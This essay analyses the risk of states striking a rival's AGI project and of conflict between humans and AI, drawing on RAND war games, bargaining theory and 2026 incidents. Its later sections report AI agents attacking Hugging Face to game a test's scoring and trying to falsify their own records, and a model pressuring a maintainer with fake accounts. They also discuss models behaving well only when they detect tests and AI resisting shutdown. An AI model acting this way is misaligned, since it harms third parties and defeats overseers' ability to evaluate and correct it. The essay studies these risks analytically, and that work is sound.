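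The risk of a first strike therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the technology. According to a passage Clark quotes from the RAND report, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Slow adoption would lower the risk, because a lagging state would have time to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages are easy to overstate, since armies adapt to each other and great powers rarely win major wars quickly even with excellent plans. If policymakers agree, they will have less reason to race or to keep their work secret.

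### Two Moonshots

RAND has used role-playing exercises to test how people reason about such a crisis. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations run for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group has to agree on a recommendation.

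*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

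Participants had to judge two technical claims, the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some proposed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous more seriously. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

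In the published findings, being "more aggressive" meant countering China's progress and accelerating America's own, which could include export controls or subsidies and not necessarily an attack. The findings support the RAND prediction that belief in a decisive advantage makes people accept more risk, but they do not show that American officials would bomb a Chinese data centre.

Girven, also of RAND, lists Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency among the other scenarios in the series. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times in the same Principals Committee format. Comparing scenarios could show whether people's choices depend on the same beliefs when the crisis begins with a cyberattack or a malfunction instead of a Chinese crash programme.

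Role-play is good for revealing what people argue about and what information they discover they need. A planner who watches several groups fail to agree on what "AGI" means learns something useful before a real crisis. Role-play is much worse for showing how likely an attack is, because nobody dies if a player chooses badly and the designers decide what the intelligence reports contain. Two Moonshots gave China a deadline of 12 months, which may have made the race seem more real than an actual intelligence report would.

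Six runs is also a very small sample. Even if one group in three would recommend an attack, there is about a 9 per cent chance that none of six groups would. Players in the same group are not independent, since one persuasive player can win over the rest. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage may also have been more hawkish already, in which case changing their view of AI might not change their recommendations much. An exercise designer could check this by giving otherwise similar groups different briefings about the advantage. Even if American players represent American leaders accurately, the results are little evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond.

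### The risk of informing leaders

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND report that leaders who know little about powerful AI may be too complacent to consider an attack, but may become readier to launch one if they come to see the technology as enormously powerful. People who advise governments on AI therefore have to decide how hard to try to convince leaders of AI's power.

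Suppose a leader who has hardly thought about AI sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival is about to gain a large advantage. An accurate briefing raises her estimate to 40 per cent. In the two-period example with a war cost of 0.1, the threshold for striking is 29 per cent, so the briefing leads her to strike when she would otherwise have waited.

The result changes if the briefing also covers what an attack might lead to. If a limited strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war with a loss of 40, that adds 0.4 to the expected loss from striking, bringing it to 0.5. The threshold rises to 67 per cent, and she waits. A briefing about what AI can do is more dangerous without an honest account of how an attack could fail or escalate.

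Delaney sees a similar problem with transparency between rivals. Shared knowledge of what each side's AI can do should make bargaining easier, and he thinks it would probably reduce the risk of war. But while inspections would calm a government if they showed that its rival's programme was modest, they could alarm it if they confirmed a large lead, unless they came with some protection against how the rival might use that lead.

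Leaving leaders uninformed is still a poor way to keep the peace, because it lowers the risk of an attack today but may raise it later. Leaders will probably learn about powerful AI eventually, perhaps from a rival's announcement or a disaster, and they would then have little time to consider anything but drastic action. A complacent government would also have done less to prepare, so in Powell's terms its p' would be lower than it needed to be. Its position would therefore fall more steeply, and it would have a stronger case for attacking.

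Clark does not assume that leaders should be kept uninformed. The participants in Two Moonshots wanted a quick way to find out whether a first-mover advantage was real and lasting, which suggests that helping leaders answer that question is a better aim for advisers than alarming or calming them. An adviser can say both that AI may become extremely powerful and that nobody knows whether it could defeat nuclear deterrence.

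### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for greater intelligence to produce quick gains. He also thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government currently sees a moment of strategic defeat approaching. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

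Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds better intelligence on foreign AI and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. His main emphasis is on resilience, with the United States dispersing and defending its data centres, strengthening its networks and infrastructure, and preparing people to cope when systems fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case. Its strategy gives priority to surviving whatever happens on the way to AGI, and does not try to win the race or slow it.

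Unlike promises, resilience works without trust, and it can help whichever side has it. If the rising state protects its AI projects well enough to cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, striking in the two-period example is worth only 0.9, and the declining state waits. The declining state also has less to fear from waiting if it makes itself harder to defeat after the shift. But waiting would become the better choice only with a very large improvement, raising p' from 0.1 to more than 0.6.

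Mazarr wants to make AI projects hard to attack. Defenders of MAIM advise nearly the opposite, because MAIM depends on the projects remaining vulnerable so that each side can stop the other. Burdette and Demelash agree with Mazarr. In a passage that Clark quotes, they recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

Because hardening takes time, a rival that expected its chance of a successful strike to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 in two years might strike before then. This is Powell's problem again, with concrete and air defences in place of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that sudden, heavy fortification could provoke an attack. Both sides would be safer if they started early, while neither believes the other is close to a decisive advantage, and routinely protected ordinary commercial data centres.

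If Mazarr is wrong and AI advances in one great leap, his strategy would still prepare the lagging state better than complacency, but it might not make waiting look safe. If he is right, a policy based on sabotage would have risked war to prevent a moment of dominance that would not have happened anyway.

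## Can an AI system itself be the rising power?

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI, rather than a state, might win a race to superintelligence, though arguments about such a race usually concern which state will win. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could end today's anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, and put itself at the top of a new hierarchy. If a superintelligence escaped its builders' control, it might take that position instead.

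They expect a race to make this more likely, because careful developers take longer than careless ones, and the least careful can decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent.

A state that takes this danger seriously has reason to want its rival to keep control of its AI. It would normally be glad to see a rival's weapons project go wrong, but a rival that lost control of a superintelligence could endanger everybody. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason. In 2024 Aschenbrenner concluded nearly the opposite,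 that the United States should race, partly because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. That would work only if the leader knew how large its lead was and was willing to give some of it up.

### Could people and AI strike a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI. He considers systems with goals that conflict with people's, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with people.

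Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against an AI, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in dispute. By fighting, people can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the resources and the AI 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. Any deal that gives people between 56 and 76 per cent is better for both than war. But if the AI estimates its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, it will reject any deal that gives it less than 48 per cent. People's minimum is still 56 per cent, so the two minimums add up to 104 per cent and no deal can satisfy both.

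Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can turn a test score into a chance of victory, and there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from. Some leaders may also assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool. Such leaders would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see no reason to bargain.

An expected shift in power could also prevent a deal between people and an AI, as it does between states in Powell's model. With AI, the terms of the deal may themselves shift power. An AI becomes a little more powerful if people let it improve itself a little, and less powerful if it accepts an off switch. Goldstein compares this to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground would give either side a military advantage.

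A war between people and an AI might be hard to limit once it had started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states keep wars limited by recognising the same obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

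His remedies include better tests, limits on the growth of AI capabilities, property rights for AI systems and perhaps a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Some of these conflict, because property and territory would give an AI something to lose but also the means to become more powerful.

### A security dilemma with a machine

People could probably stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent, so they would have a reason to act early. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act even earlier. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma because each side might strike first even if both would rather cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game with two stable outcomes, one in which neither side attacks and one in which both do. Which outcome occurs depends largely on what each side expects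 the other to do.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, says most earlier writers concentrated on an AI that pursues its assigned objective in a way nobody anticipated, and neglected one that sees people as a threat to its existence. Stephen Hawking illustrated the first danger with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam, without any malice towards ants.

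The two dangers call for different policies. A credible promise not to delete systems that cooperate might keep an AI from attacking to avoid being shut down, but it would not stop an AI whose work, as a side effect, used up resources people need.

The AI's half of the dilemma requires a system that acts to avoid being shut down. An AI doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to do this, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. The argument is weaker for a system whose only goal is to finish one task, which loses little by stopping afterwards.

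### Capability, intent and control

A government with access to an AI model can test it far more often than it can test a foreign army. But frontier models can often detect that they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 per cent of real opportunities, but detects 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see harm in only 2 per cent of tests. If the model's successor detected 90 per cent of tests, that figure would fall to 1 per cent, even if the successor were just as dangerous in use.

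Intent is even harder to assess. An AI can have an intention in Jervis's sense without being conscious, because he defined intentions by what an actor will do. But that intention may not be stable. Developers reward a model for what it does in training, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour there but lead the model to act differently elsewhere. An analyst who has learned how a model acts in one setting may therefore know little about how it will act in another.

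Deterrence works only on an actor that has something to lose. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. That may be too pessimistic, because an AI with goals would need chips and electricity, and people could threaten to cut them off. But the threat would be weak against an AI with copies elsewhere, and useless against one that expected people to shut it down whatever it did.

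The Federation of American Scientists' formula for threat multiplies capability by intent. The federation also considers control, but leaves it out of the formula. An AI without hostile intent therefore scores zero, even though it could do great harm if the people running it could not see what it was doing or stop it in time.

Control depends partly on capability, because more capable systems tend to be harder to supervise, and people check AI less carefully as it becomes more reliable. It also depends on the organisation that runs the system. An intelligence service that stole a rival's model could measure what the model can do, but it would learn little about how well the rival supervises it. The American agencies' remark that humans must keep control doesn't address how well China controls its own systems, which the agencies would find very hard to assess.

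### Two incidents in 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

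The incident is good evidence that AI agents can organise themselves without human direction. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Together they achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. They also duplicated work and got into conflicts. Goldstein had argued that AI systems would not need a government to fight people, only enough collective decision-making to pool their resources. The agents managed a crude version of that within days.

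The incident is much weaker evidence that AI wants power. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set. Some risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to get information for the others, which does not suggest a strong drive to survive. But the instrumental convergence argument does not require grand ambitions, and a very narrow goal was enough to lead hundreds of agents to break into another company.

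METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. It also left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

In the second incident, a July test by Britain's AISI, a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment in October.

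AISI replayed the scenario and published the results the same month in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked it about such attacks separately, it often answered that they would be harmful. A model's statements about what is right may therefore be as poor a guide to its conduct as a government's speeches about peace are to its own.

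The AISI incident provides little evidence about power, since the model was carrying out a task with some of its protections removed, but it does illustrate a problem with measuring safety. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater safety, as with the successor in the earlier example.

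### Who attacked?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested how American officials and analysts might respond to an AI that had escaped control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 participants in all, about a third of them current or former officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world with unknown motives.

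The participants' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

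Suppose a state loses nothing extra by choosing the right response. It loses 100 units if it mobilises against China when an AI was responsible, and 60 if it cooperates with China when China was responsible. If it only strengthens its defences, it loses 30 in either case, because it delays the right response. An official who sees a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible and a 40 per cent chance that an AI was expects to lose 40 units by mobilising, 36 by cooperating and 30 by only strengthening defences. She should mobilise only if she is more than 70 per cent sure that China was responsible, and cooperate only if she is more than 50 per cent sure that an AI was.

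Participants looked for options of this third kind, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China for such a crisis and a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI. Some thought they would need that understanding to communicate with it. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively with its present capabilities.

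The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the designers chose to emphasise loss of control. They also made the second turn easier than a real crisis by telling participants for certain who was responsible. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR's investigators access and over a thousand records of what the agents had done. Even so, METR did not publish its account until more than six weeks after the attack, and it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

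A threat may also involve both a state and an AI. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked the United States, China would bear some responsibility even if no Chinese official had ordered the attack. An AI could also work through a government. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send copies of itself to foreign governments with much to gain and promise to help them dominate the world. Analysts would then see a rival state growing stronger very quickly and might never look for the AI behind it.

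### Is an AI really like a state?

Present AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and no great power depends so heavily on the people it might fight. The attack on Hugging Face eased on 12 July after many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR does not know why the runs ended, but the agents could not have continued without computers that people owned and maintained.

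*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a partnership based on AI needing what people supply would not last once AI became far more capable. Some people hope that this need will be permanent, so that humanity keeps its bargaining power. The paper draws on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which each side's share depends on what it would have without a deal.

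In a simple example, people and AI can produce 100 units together. At first, people alone can produce 20 and AI alone can produce nothing. If they split the other 80 equally, people get 60. Later, the AI can run factories and produce 70 alone, and it can also take away everything people would have without a deal. Only 30 units are left to split, so people get 15, less than the 20 they could once produce without AI. Under Nash's theory, either side can therefore end up worse off than it was before the two met.

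Another objection is that the comparison with a state gives AI motives it may not have. Critics cited by the Federation of American Scientists complain that many demonstrations of scheming rely on artificial settings or explicit prompts. They want researchers to distinguish what a model can do under special conditions from what it is likely to do unprompted. People can also easily read too much into a model's language. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the other agents' messages, but a model trained on human writing could produce those words without feeling anything.

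Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could come to seek power without human-like motives. They expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they expect states that neglect power to lose influence to those that seek it. They also point out that power helps with almost any goal. These arguments explain how power-seeking AI might arise, but not how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that it would emerge by 2043.

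No AI system today is a rising power in the way a state can be. The comparison is most useful for identifying what would have to change before one could be, above all AI's dependence on people and the narrowness of its aims.

### What would count as a warning?

Complacency is a particular danger here because the evidence of safety could look very good. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 tests without doing anything harmful. By the usual statistical standard, it might still do harm in up to about 0.3 per cent of cases, or 30,000 times a day if people used it 10 million times a day. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that shares its designers' goals may stop sharing them if it has to compete with powerful systems that do not.

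An AI that cheats on a test may have no aim beyond the test. Agents would be more worrying if they kept pursuing a goal after their task ended, gathered money or computing power the task did not require, or copied themselves to avoid being shut down. Attempts to deceive people would matter more than attempts to deceive software. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scoring system, never people.

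Governments should also track how much they could still do without AI. They could test this by switching AI off for a day in a ministry or a power company and seeing what stopped working. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but did not know which ones they could safely turn off, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. If a government was afraid to run this test because too much would fail, then whatever the AI's aims, people would already have lost much of their bargaining power.
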